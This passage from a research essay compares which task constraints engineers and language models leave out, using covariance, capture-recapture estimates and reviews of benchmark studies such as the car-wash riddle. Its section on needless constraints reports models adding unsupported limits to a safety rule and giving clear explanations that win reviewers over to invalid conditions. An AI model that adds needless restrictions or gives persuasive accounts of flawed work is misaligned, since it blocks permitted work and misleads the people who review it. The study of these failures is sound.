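Now suppose the same 20 constraints are hard for both authors. Each author omits a hard constraint with probability 0.8 and any of the other 80 with probability 0.1. Each still omits 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.1 = 24 on average. But the expected number of joint omissions is now 20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.1² = 12.8 + 0.8 = 13.6, more than twice as many. The covariance is 0.136 − 0.0576 = 0.0784.

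Finally, suppose that 20 constraints are hard only for the engineer, a different 20 are hard only for the model, and 60 are easy for both. The engineer and the model again omit 24 each on average. The average number that both omit is 20 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.6 from the first group, 1.6 from the second, and 60 × 0.1² = 0.6 from the rest, for a total of 3.8. The covariance is −0.0196.

When the engineer leaves out a constraint, the model has a 24% chance of leaving it out too if their omissions are unrelated. That chance is 57% if the same constraints are hard for both, and 16% if different constraints are hard for each.

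The alternative to asking a model is often asking a colleague. A second engineer from the same population finds the same constraints hard, so two engineers jointly omit 13.6 constraints in both the second and the third case. In the second case, the model helps exactly as much as the colleague would. In the third, it leaves 3.8 omissions where the colleague would leave 13.6. Even in the second case, asking reduces the omissions from 24 to 13.6, though the engineer may wrongly assume that only 5.76 remain.

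### Why overlap between the lists misleads

In practice nobody knows that the robot needs 100 constraints. A project manager sees two lists and may be reassured if they largely agree. There is also a standard way to turn agreement into an estimate of the total, called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the pond. For constraints, the same reasoning gives

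estimated total = (number the human found × number the model found) / number both found

The method assumes that a constraint on the human's list is no more likely than any other to appear on the model's list. That assumption fails when the same constraints are hard for both. For example, if a task has 100 constraints, and the human and the model each independently have a 20% chance of listing each of 20 hard constraints and a 90% chance of listing each of the other 80, each lists 76 on average. Their lists share an average of 20 × 0.2² + 80 × 0.9² = 65.6 constraints, so the estimated total is 76 × 76 / 65.6, or about 88. The combined list already contains 86.4, so the estimate implies that both omitted fewer than two constraints, when they actually omitted 13.6.

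| Average result | Unrelated omissions | Same 20 hard for both | Different 20 hard for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 57.8 | 65.6 | 55.8 |
| Found by at least one | 94.2 | 86.4 | 96.2 |
| Capture-recapture estimate of the total | 100 | 88.0 | 103.5 |
| Apparently still missing | 5.8 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| Actually still missing | 5.8 | 13.6 | 3.8 |

The estimate is right only when omissions are unrelated. It is most reassuring in the case with the most omissions and most alarming in the case with the fewest.

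If each author omits 24 of the 100 constraints, the number that both include is 100 − 24 − 24 + the number that both omit. With the length of the lists fixed, each additional constraint that both omit therefore adds one to the number that both include, because one fewer of each author's omissions falls on a constraint that the other included.

### Weighting by severity

The calculations so far treat all omissions as equally serious. An alternative is to assign each constraint a loss, defined as the expected harm if the specification omits it. This loss depends on how often the hazard arises and how bad the result is.

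If the same 20 constraints are hard for both authors, and each carries ten times the loss of an easy one, the 12.8 hard constraints still missing account for 128 units of loss and the 0.8 easy ones for 0.8 units. Hard constraints therefore make up over 99% of the remaining loss. The two authors have missed 13.6% of the constraints the robot needs, but these account for 46% of the total possible loss (128.8 of 280 units).

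If the easy constraints carry ten times the loss of the hard ones, the same 13.6 omissions account for only about 2.5% of the total loss. A study that reports only how many constraints both authors missed can't distinguish these situations.

Littlewood and colleagues make the same adjustment for software. They weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail, because a method that finds many minor faults may improve reliability very little. The formula is the same except that the averages and covariance are weighted. In the example with severe hard constraints, each author misses 60% of the loss. If their omissions were independent, both would miss 36% of it, and the covariance raises this to 46%.

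### The reference list

All these calculations require a reference list of constraints. If the list is made by merging what the human and the model proposed and removing the errors, it can't contain anything that both omitted, so the measured joint omission is always zero.

A merged list not only hides the problem but also makes the two authors seem to complement each other. When the same 20 constraints are hard for both, the merged list would have 86.4 entries, and each author would appear to have omitted 10.4 of them, or 12%. If they omitted constraints independently, both would omit about 1.4% of the entries. The measured figure is zero, so the covariance is negative. The same happens with any pair of authors who each miss something on the merged list, even if they tend to miss the same constraints.

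Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments that treated a result as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, with no separate check, so errors common to both could go unnoticed. Their own experiment used a gold program as its reference, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They concede that all 28 programs could share a fault, but add that any such fault would only strengthen their conclusion. A study that found few joint omissions could not make this argument, because a gap in its reference list would make joint omissions seem rarer than they were.

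Asking another person to extend the list helps only a little. In the case of shared difficulty, a third author with the same weaknesses would find only about 3.3 of the 13.6 missing constraints. The reference therefore has to draw on something other than people or models thinking about the task, or on evidence that appeared after they finished.

Incident reports record harm that happened, such as a burn from a cup that cracked on cold stone. They leave out hazards that people avoided and injuries that nobody reported. Older reports may also be in a model's training data, so reports written after its training ended make a fairer test. Field observation could reveal a loose shelf or a grandfather's shaking hand, but a few weeks in a few homes will seldom include a rare accident. A simulation can run the same errand thousands of times and show a lamp cord dragging the pitcher off the table,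 even if nobody thought of it beforehand. But it can only show hazards that depend on things its builders modelled, such as the cord or the way tea spills. Several sources with different gaps make a better reference than one, though the result will still be incomplete.

### A study that could decide the matter

In a convincing study, a group of engineers and a fixed version of a model would receive the same task description and the same information about the scene. Each engineer would work alone and without a model, and each model run would start afresh. The organisers would freeze every list of constraints before anyone compared them. They would also limit the length of each list, since a list of 10,000 constraints might omit very little but be useless to a reviewer.

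Comparing one engineer with one model run would not be enough to measure shared omission. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs even when the populations they come from show no such tendency, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased. Even with 30 engineers, a true omission rate of 0.8 could be measured as anything from about 0.65 to 0.95. The study would also need many tasks, because a result about carrying tea might not hold for moving furniture.

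A separate team that had seen none of the lists would compile the reference from later incidents, observation and simulation. The organisers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a match. "Keep the cup upright" and "do not tilt the cup beyond ten degrees" probably express the same constraint. "Avoid harming anyone" covers every injury in the house, and counting it as a match for all of them would leave almost no omissions. Under very strict rules, a difference in wording would count as an omission. Knight and Leveson had a small version of this problem because two correct programs could round slightly differently, so they gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers. When matching constraints, the judges should apply the rules without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each entry.

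The people who rate severity should not know who omitted which constraints, either. Otherwise they may reason that a constraint absent from every list can't matter much, and give low ratings to the omissions the study is meant to find.

The organisers could then estimate u_H and u_M for each constraint and calculate the covariance, first by count and then by severity. They should do the same for pairs of engineers, to show whether a model adds more than a colleague would. A positive covariance could arise because some constraints are hard for any author, so it would not by itself prove that shared text is the cause. It would support the shared-text view if the joint omissions were mostly constraints like the upright cup, but if they were mostly rare hazards, ordinary difficulty would be the simpler explanation.

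The overlap audit that Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals has several of these features. The clinician records a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the model's answer. A locked version of the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a standard fixed in advance. They then sort the cases by whether both were right, only the model was wrong, only the clinician was wrong, or both were wrong.

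Amoei and colleagues give a worked example in which a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times that rate. As an example of a limit, Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, with a separate, stricter limit for cases that involve serious harm.

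Small audits can't support such a fine distinction. By their calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. Specifications could be easier to study if authors omit as much as in the three cases above. Ten tasks with 100 constraints each would produce about 136 joint omissions if the same constraints were hard for both humans and models, compared with about 58 if their omissions were unrelated. Severe constraints would still be hard to study. Amoei and colleagues note that if an outcome occurs in about 1% of cases, roughly 1,000 cases will yield only ten examples, too few for a precise estimate.

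The audit differs from the proposed study mainly in its reference. A hospital can ask experts to settle the diagnosis of every patient in the sample. A specification has no fixed set of cases, so the team must find the constraints before it can score anyone on them. Amoei and colleagues also want the hospital to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. They know of no hospital that has published the four-way count for its own unaided clinicians and a locked model.

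## Whether models lack the obvious constraints or fail to mention them

The strong form of the shared-text argument requires that models lack the knowledge people leave unsaid, not just that they tend not to mention it. Much of the evidence on this comes from questions about the colours of ordinary things.

### Green bananas and black sheep

Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described reporting bias in 2013. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more likely to occur in text than "people breathe".

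The bias is easy to measure with colours, because people can supply the right answers. Paik and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana". They also published human judgments of the colours of 521 common objects, which other researchers now use to test models. A year later, Liu and colleagues found that this colour bias was weaker in very large models.

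*Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found traces of it in later models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrated black as a colour for sheep, because "black sheep" is an idiom and people rarely need to mention that a sheep is white. But given one of the 521 objects and two colours, GPT-4 picked the more plausible colour 94.6% of the time. It was right about 89% of the time on shapes and materials from another collection. This was a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, which is now old.

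Learning from text alone still seems to be a disadvantage, perhaps because text reflects typical colours less reliably than photographs, where most sheep are white. Cui and colleagues also had models rank all the possible colours of an object. Their method compares a plain sentence, such as "There is a penguin", with one that adds a colour, assuming that a plausible addition changes the meaning less. A model trained on pictures and captions agreed with people's rankings slightly better than a text-only model ten times its size (a rank correlation of 0.63 against 0.59).

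However, colour is the sort of ordinary fact that photographs show best. A photograph of someone carrying tea shows that the cup is level, but not that it has to be. Captions also omit things, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examines whether people who describe pictures for training data need specific instructions to include what they would otherwise leave out. The same paper credits large collections of common-sense statements with overcoming this problem in text. Researchers built those collections to give models information that ordinary writing lacked, so the written record now includes some of the common knowledge that people usually leave unsaid.

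On this evidence, a current model can probably predict that tea will spill from a tilted cup. But the description of the tea errand doesn't mention tilt, whereas a question that asks a model to choose between two colours already mentions colour.

### The car-wash question

In a riddle that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Every driver knows this constraint and hardly anyone would bother to write it down, so it belongs in the same group as the upright cup.

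Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many different models, put the question to 53 of them. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reports that 11 models chose to drive on a single attempt. Over ten attempts each, five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 gave both answers. Opper has a commercial interest in these results, since the write-up recommends its own product as part of the remedy.

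Those 15 models are the most informative, because a model that sometimes gives the right reason must have the knowledge but not always use it. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained that the car needs to be at the car wash. In another, it observed that walking 50 metres takes less than a minute. Some of the 33 models that never answered correctly may also have had the knowledge. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense for an automatic wash, which the car has to go through, but still chose to walk. Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to these 33 models, but ten failures on one question can't establish that. Later in the article, he attributes the failures to a habit about short distances and denies that the models lack the capability.

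A correct answer can also mislead. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on its single attempt, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Only seven of the 53 models chose to drive more often. More than a quarter of the people made the same mistake as most of the models, though they were choosing between two buttons and had little reason to think hard.

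A test with more questions suggests the same. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday physical tasks, each with an impossible premise hidden among details that invite calculation. All 12 often missed the impossibility, and more so as the distracting details increased. The researchers attribute the failures to "suppression rather than absence of commonsense knowledge" and report that a slight change to the prompt largely restores the knowledge.

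If clutter makes a model fail and a reminder makes it succeed, the model probably had the knowledge all along. But the reminder may instead make the model more likely to reject any premise, including sound ones.

### Taking the constraint away

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing the constraint. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, the car can stay at home. A model that said "drive" because the car was needed will now say "walk", but one that has merely learned to answer such questions with "drive" will still do so.

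Their main set, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by only a few words. In one pair "couch" becomes "lamp", which turns an object too heavy to carry into one that a person can carry. Let p_A be the share of answers that choose the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies. Let p_R be the share that choose the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. The selectivity of a model is

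S = p_A − p_R

GPT-5.4, for example, chose the constrained action in 92% of its answers when the constraint applied and in 31% when it didn't, so its selectivity S is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The table gives some other results and adds a hypothetical model that always picks the constrained action. S is calculated before rounding.

| Who answered | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
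| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Imaginary model that always drives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The imaginary model would get full marks on a test that used only the first version of each scenario. Real models benefit from the same weakness in such tests. A fairer score is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions, p_A and 1 − p_R. Accuracy on the first version alone exceeds that average by

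p_A − (p_A + 1 − p_R)/2 = (p_R − (1 − p_A))/2

Testing a model only on constraint-present versions overstates its paired score by half the difference between the rate at which it applies absent constraints and the rate at which it misses real ones. For GPT-5.4, the overstatement is (0.31 − 0.08)/2, or about 0.11. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so this usual kind of test overstates the performance of all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the constraint-present versions and fourth on the paired score.

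Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The comparison favors the raters because Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of its five raters agreed on the right action in each version, then used the same ratings as the human benchmark.

Presence constraints remained hard for the models even when they applied. These constraints require an object to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. The ten models chose the right action 73% of the time on these constraints, compared with 92% to 100% for the four other families. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

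The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a broader set of 500 prompts by the same researchers, shows the same weakness. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and between 82% and 93% on the other constraint families. In some HOB scenarios, the misleading cue comes in three strengths, and accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest. The hidden constraint was the same at all three strengths, so it's hard to blame these failures on missing knowledge.

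Seven models with open weights, which let researchers read off exact probabilities, show how a constraint can count for something and still lose. Li and colleagues calculated a score for each answer:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. The distance to the car wash ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, as did the distance to a coffee shop in a comparison task, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. The car-wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop score, but started lower. It would have stayed below zero at every distance if the need for the car had determined the answer. The gap between the two scores averaged between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. In six of the seven models, a short distance favoured walking more strongly than this gap favoured driving, and these models switched to driving only once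 the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered the riddle correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking. An average shift of −2.5 lowers that score to −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of driving.

In all seven models, the errand shifts the answer towards driving. This is evidence against the idea that the models lack the constraint entirely, although a loose association between cars and driving could produce some of the shift. Li and colleagues claim only to describe the models' behaviour and leave open what happens inside them.

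In another test, the prompt stated the constraint outright, for example by adding that the couch is far too heavy to carry. For comparison, another version added an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's light grey cover. Llama 4 Scout gained 16 percentage points from the relevant clause and GPT-OSS-120B gained 12. These models had missed the constraint in 20% and 13% of answers, so the clause recovered most of the loss. But the clause supplies the fact, so a model could use it even if it had not already learned that couches are heavy.

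Telling a model to list preconditions is closer to asking it for constraints. Li and colleagues had four models name the conditions necessary for the goal, and none became reliably more selective. GPT-5.4 applied real constraints no more often than before, and it applied absent ones about 5 points more often. On HOB, where the paired versions are less closely matched, the same instruction seemed to raise GPT-5.4's score by 9 points. This is a reason for caution about the recovery that *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* reports. Because Li and colleagues scored the final choices, their results don't show that the lists were bad. A model could have written down that the car must be at the car wash and then recommended walking. They also tested snapshots from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

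### Looking around and asking

Unlike a model answering a riddle, a household robot can inspect the kitchen for hazards or ask the resident about them.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models control of a simulated phone in 205 scenarios where the user's request leaves out something important, to test whether the models would look for it. For example, a user who asks to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep active projects and any file without a backup. The model isn't told these requirements, but it can work them out by inspecting the phone. It passes a scenario only if it meets all the criteria, usually three to five. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios and met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario.

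These figures are weak evidence about ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose scenarios that make models fail. They revised each draft until a model failed it or they reached a set number of revisions. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The requirement that one pass is useful here because it means each scenario was possible for at least one leading model.

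In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one ear each, to listen to a podcast. In a successful run, the model opened the audio settings, found the balance skewed to the right, and changed the settings so that both people would hear everything. In many unsuccessful runs, the model never checked the settings. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met some but not all of the criteria, and a recurring fault was acting without checking calendars, connected devices or existing settings. They did not allow the models to ask the user anything. A model can have the information that each ear normally gets only half of a stereo recording and still fail if it doesn't work out how the sound will reach two people.

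*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether models asked. It tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. With complete instructions, the models finished the task in 77.0% of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7%. With the constraints left out, they finished the task in 77.5% of runs and obeyed the constraints in 4.7%, but never did both in the same run.

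The 4.7% is not as bad as it looks, because many of the constraints forbid access to particular accounts or data. Like the loose shelf, such a rule is something nobody could be sure of without being told. Still, a sensible agent would ask before using something that might be off limits, and the models seldom did.

Huang and colleagues never answered the models' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which a model asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions. This raised the success rate by 24 points when the goal was missing and by 3 points when the constraints were missing. About three-quarters of the runs with complete instructions succeeded, so these gains imply that models asked questions in roughly a third of the runs without a goal and about one in twenty of the runs without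 constraints.

The difference makes sense, because a model gets stuck without information about what to produce but can finish a task without information about what is forbidden. The tea robot, for example, can carry a cup to a table without taking the shelf into account.

Models may miss unstated requirements even when they are explicitly told to ask about them. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) told seven models to interview a user who wanted a website and find out what the first description had left out. Another language model played the user and revealed a requirement only when a question touched on it. Across 101 websites, the best interviewer, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements, and none of the others uncovered more than 20%. GPT-5.2 uncovered 13%, even though it used almost all of its 20 turns.

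The models did much worse on some subjects than on others. DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered almost half of the requirements about how users interact with the site and what it displays, but no model uncovered more than about 1% of those about visual style. This resembles Siddique's example of a hazard list that omits an entire kind of hazard.

None of the hidden requirements in Jin and colleagues' test concerned safety, and a model might ask about burns more readily than about fonts. The scoring also gave no credit for good questions about anything the researchers hadn't listed. Still, a model can learn a person's taste in visual style only by asking them, and the same is true of the loose shelf and the grandfather's shaking hand.

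### Needless constraints

A model can also make the opposite mistake and propose unnecessary constraints. The tea robot has to keep a full cup upright, but it may turn an empty one upside down to put it in the dishwasher. A rule against carrying any cup within two metres of an electrical device would prevent the robot from working in most kitchens.

In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) observed models adding such rules. They gave eight model variants a formal rule meant to identify the conditions in which an automated car keeps to its lane. The rule disagreed with 27 of 198 simulated runs, and the models had to repair it with minimal changes. All eight produced a rule that agreed with every run, but several did so partly by adding limits that the car's stated operating conditions did not support.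 One edit changed "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8".

A limit like that looks prudent, and a clear explanation can mislead a reviewer into accepting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the worst rule but explained it most clearly. Experts judged only 20% of the rule's conditions to be valid, yet gave the explanation full marks for clarity. GPT-5 in thinking mode wrote a rule with no invalid conditions, but its explanation got half marks.

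Gaaloul and colleagues call their study preliminary. It covers one rule for one system, and the models were fitting that rule to existing data, which encourages tight boundaries around the data. Someone who asks for the constraints on a new errand has no such data. But all ten models in CORE-100 also applied constraints that weren't there, in everyday scenarios with no data to fit. Many of the constraints GPT-4o proposed for Brunke and colleagues also weren't on the reference list, although some may have been sensible ones that the list had left out.

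Attempts to make models more careful can make the problem worse. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was unavailable, it applied constraints that weren't present 31 points more often, but didn't notice real ones any more often. They also used GPT-5.4 to grade other models' answers. When the grading instructions mentioned the constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in scenarios where the constraint no longer applied. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the known results on all 480 sampled answers.

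This complicates the distinction between proposing a constraint and recognising one. If a model agrees that any constraint matters once someone names it, its agreement is poor evidence that it already knew the constraint. An automatic reviewer like the one Wu and colleagues use may also approve a rule largely because another model has mentioned it.

### What models propose, recognise and lack

Models probably propose most of the constraints that people often write down, such as keeping off the hot stove. The best direct evidence is still how GPT-4o performed when Brunke and colleagues gave it a single request, though their reference list mixed familiar hazards with less familiar ones. Models' high scores on most families in CORE-100 are consistent with this, but the models earned them by choosing answers rather than proposing constraints.

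Constraints that everybody knows but few people write down are different, because models seem to know most of them. Models use this knowledge when someone states the constraint or when nothing in the question suggests a conflicting answer, but they often don't mention it when something else in the question is more prominent. A model might well propose "keep the cup upright", now a stock example in robotics papers, and not mention that the table has to be there. The strong form of the shared-text argument, that models don't learn what people leave unwritten, therefore fails for these constraints. The weaker form, that models are less likely to mention what people leave unwritten even when they know it, could still be true. It needs more evidence, though, because the car-wash results can be explained more simply by the short distance swaying the model's answer.

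These experiments provide almost no evidence about constraints that are rare but documented, because their scenarios are everyday ones by design. None resembles a glass cup that cracks on cold stone. A model may readily accept a warning about the cup because it fits what the model has learned about glass and heat, but the model might not think of the warning unprompted.

Models do lack the knowledge that the shelf is loose. A model can include that constraint in the specification only if it looks in the right place, asks the right question, or someone volunteers the information, and these experiments give little reason to expect that it will ask.

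Most of these conclusions come from forced choices or from how agents behave, not from asking models to list constraints. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash has already reduced the problem to two options, and the question is odd enough to suggest a catch. The answer also doesn't show what the model considered. A model that says "walk" might have put "the car must be at the car wash" at the top of a list of constraints, while one that says "drive" might have left it out. An agent that deletes a file without a backup might have warned against doing so if someone had first asked it for the risks.

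Researchers could find out whether a model lacks a constraint or just fails to mention it by asking the model about the same errand in three separate conversations. In the first, it would list the constraints without options or hints. In the second, it would say whether each constraint on a given list applies, and the list would include plausible ones that don't. In the third, it would choose what to do, which would show whether it acts on the constraints it can name. Constraints that it accepted in the second conversation but didn't list in the first would be ones it knows but doesn't mention, provided that it also rejected the ones that don't apply.

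## Whether human and model omissions coincide

No published study appears to have counted the constraints that a person and a model both leave out of the same formal task specification. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people and models listed the weaknesses of scientific papers or the hazards of braking systems, and from others in which they answered questions or made forecasts. Listing weaknesses or hazards resembles writing a specification because nobody tells the writer how many items there are to find. Answering questions and forecasting resemble it less, but they have known answers, so researchers can count how often a person and a model are both wrong.

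### Listing the weaknesses of a paper

Experts leave out a good deal even when asked a direct question. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which seven specialists in fields such as oncology and virology assessed 24 papers that bear on whether a virus resembling the mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists read each paper without seeing any model's answers. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano) completed the same questionnaire. Several questions called for a list, such as the paper's limitations as evidence or the features of its method that most affect how strong the findings are.

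For 75 of these open questions, counting each paper separately, the researchers merged the three specialists' answers and compared the result with each model's answer. In 67 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something a specialist had mentioned. In 62, it added something that the paper supported and that all three specialists had left out. The other models had similar results, with omissions in 64 to 68 answers and supported additions in 51 to 62.

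These counts show that omissions are common, but not how serious they are. A trivial detail counted as much as a fatal flaw, and some of the points the models "omitted" were irrelevant, such as a description of the results where the question asked about the method. The counts also exclude anything that both the authors and the models omitted, because a reference made from the authors' own answers can't contain it.

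The study used GPT-5 to score the overlap between pairs of answers from 0 to 4. Answers from a specialist and a model overlapped about as much as answers from two specialists, and answers from two models overlapped much more. When asked for a paper's limitations, the specialists tended to name different but compatible ones, while the models tended to name the same ones.

The scores measure overlap in what answers include, and they may make specialists' and models' omissions look more alike than they were because answer length was not fixed. The models tended to cover points from several specialists at once, and a broad answer overlaps with many others simply because it contains more. If all the answers had the same length, more overlap in what two authors include would mean more overlap in what they omit, and the scores would imply that a model shares roughly as many omissions with a specialist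 as a second specialist does.

On questions about method, the models tended not to discuss whether the sample was large enough or mention the country where the study took place. They were also less likely than the specialists to point out possible errors or missing information. Small samples are a common criticism of medical research, so the models probably didn't skip sample size for lack of training text about it. The models also made points that the specialists left out. For example, they mentioned that preserved tissue loses genetic material, which can make a virus harder to detect. Some of the specialists probably knew this but didn't think to say it.

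### One shared find out of eighteen

The questionnaire also covered contradictions within each paper. A single trainee clinician-scientist did this part of the human assessment and found 13 contradictions, which the team then discussed. Given the full papers, GPT-5 found one of those 13 and five that the trainee had missed. It also reported two that were not real. Gemini 2.5 Pro found none of the 13 but found three others.

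Together, the trainee and GPT-5 found 18 real contradictions, only one of which they both found. Whether this means that people and models catch different things depends on how many contradictions the papers contain. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 13 × 6 / 1 = 78. If the papers do contain 78, one shared find is the overlap expected by chance. If they contain many fewer, the trainee and GPT-5 tended to find different contradictions, and if they contain many more, the two tended to find the same ones and so to miss the same ones. One more shared find, with the same totals for each reader, would have halved the estimate to 39. Nobody knows the true number, so these results don't show whether the omissions coincided.

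A follow-up test offers some evidence that the trainee and the models missed some of the same contradictions. The researchers gave the models only the passages that contained the trainee's 13 contradictions. GPT-5 now found 12 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also found six contradictions in these passages that the trainee had missed. The trainee and the models had all overlooked these six when they read the full papers, unless the models had already found some of them there.

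The researchers attribute the models' poor first results to limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but they had chosen models whose windows could hold a whole paper and the questionnaire. It seems more likely that the models overlooked the contradictions amid the other text, much as the need for the car was overlooked in the car-wash riddle. A trainee who skims a dense table can miss the same contradiction as a model that overlooks one line among thousands, but neither omission has anything to do with what people leave unwritten.

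### Hazard analysis with ChatGPT

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of human and model analyses on real safety work. They applied the hazard analysis method STPA to automatic emergency brakes in cars and to a system that adjusts electricity use to match supply, using human experts' published analyses of each system as baselines. Two independent teams of experts took part in the experiments and checked the results.

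The researchers varied how often ChatGPT and the experts exchanged work, and in which direction. They concluded that ChatGPT was too unreliable to do the analysis without experts, but that experts who interacted with it more could do better than experts alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made its output more relevant, but more conservative and less comprehensive. The model is now three years old, so these results are weak evidence of how many hazards a current one would find.

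Qi and colleagues also sort risks into four groups, according to whether safety analysts can identify them and whether the model can. Both can identify the common hazards. The model may identify documented risks that an analyst has overlooked, like the glass cup on cold stone. The analyst may identify risks that are new or particular to one system, like the loose shelf. Neither can identify the remaining risks, and the researchers describe shrinking this group as the ultimate goal of safety work.

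That scheme describes the hopeful view well, but it misses a kind of joint omission. Qi and colleagues say that analysts cannot overlook the most common hazards because everyone knows them. However, an engineer and a model can both leave out a known hazard, such as the tilted cup, and the scheme would place this omission among the risks known to both.

The method of analysis, STPA, can also make two lists agree. For the command that applies the brakes, the published human analysis lists four dangers: no braking, inadequate braking when there is no risk of collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too short a time. STPA requires analysts to consider almost exactly these possibilities for every command, so a person and a model who both follow it will produce similar lists even if they know quite different things. But analysts must supply the circumstances themselves, so both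 lists could still leave out an important one, such as a lorry following closely behind the car. Comparing the lists would not reveal that omission.

### Wrong answers to the same questions

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 people online and collected their answers to 3,957 questions from eight sources. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, others whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and many tested knowledge of different cultures. Some participants had help from a model, but the results here come from those who did not.

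Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as the model's.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of the questions, or about 870. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0%, or about 515. The difference of nine percentage points is the covariance of their errors.

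Sonnet was wrong on 59% of the questions that people got wrong, compared with 20% of the questions they got right. It could still correct many human errors, since it had the right answer to 41% of the questions that people got wrong, but a model with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would have had the right answer to 65% of them.

Shi and colleagues also report how strongly errors were correlated on the questions they held back for testing. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that both parties are wrong on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and another model, Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who always knew which of two answers to trust would have scored 79.1% with Sonnet and people, compared with 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven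 of the eight sources, even though they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

Mixing easy and hard sources could create some of this correlation. If everyone did badly on deception and well on cultural facts, errors would coincide across the whole set even if they were unrelated within each source. The next table therefore lists the five sources with the most test questions separately. The final column is the product of the two error rates.

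| Test questions | People wrong | Sonnet wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural facts (1,227) | 29.0% | 27.2% | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| Household robot tasks (511) | 15.3% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 3.3% |
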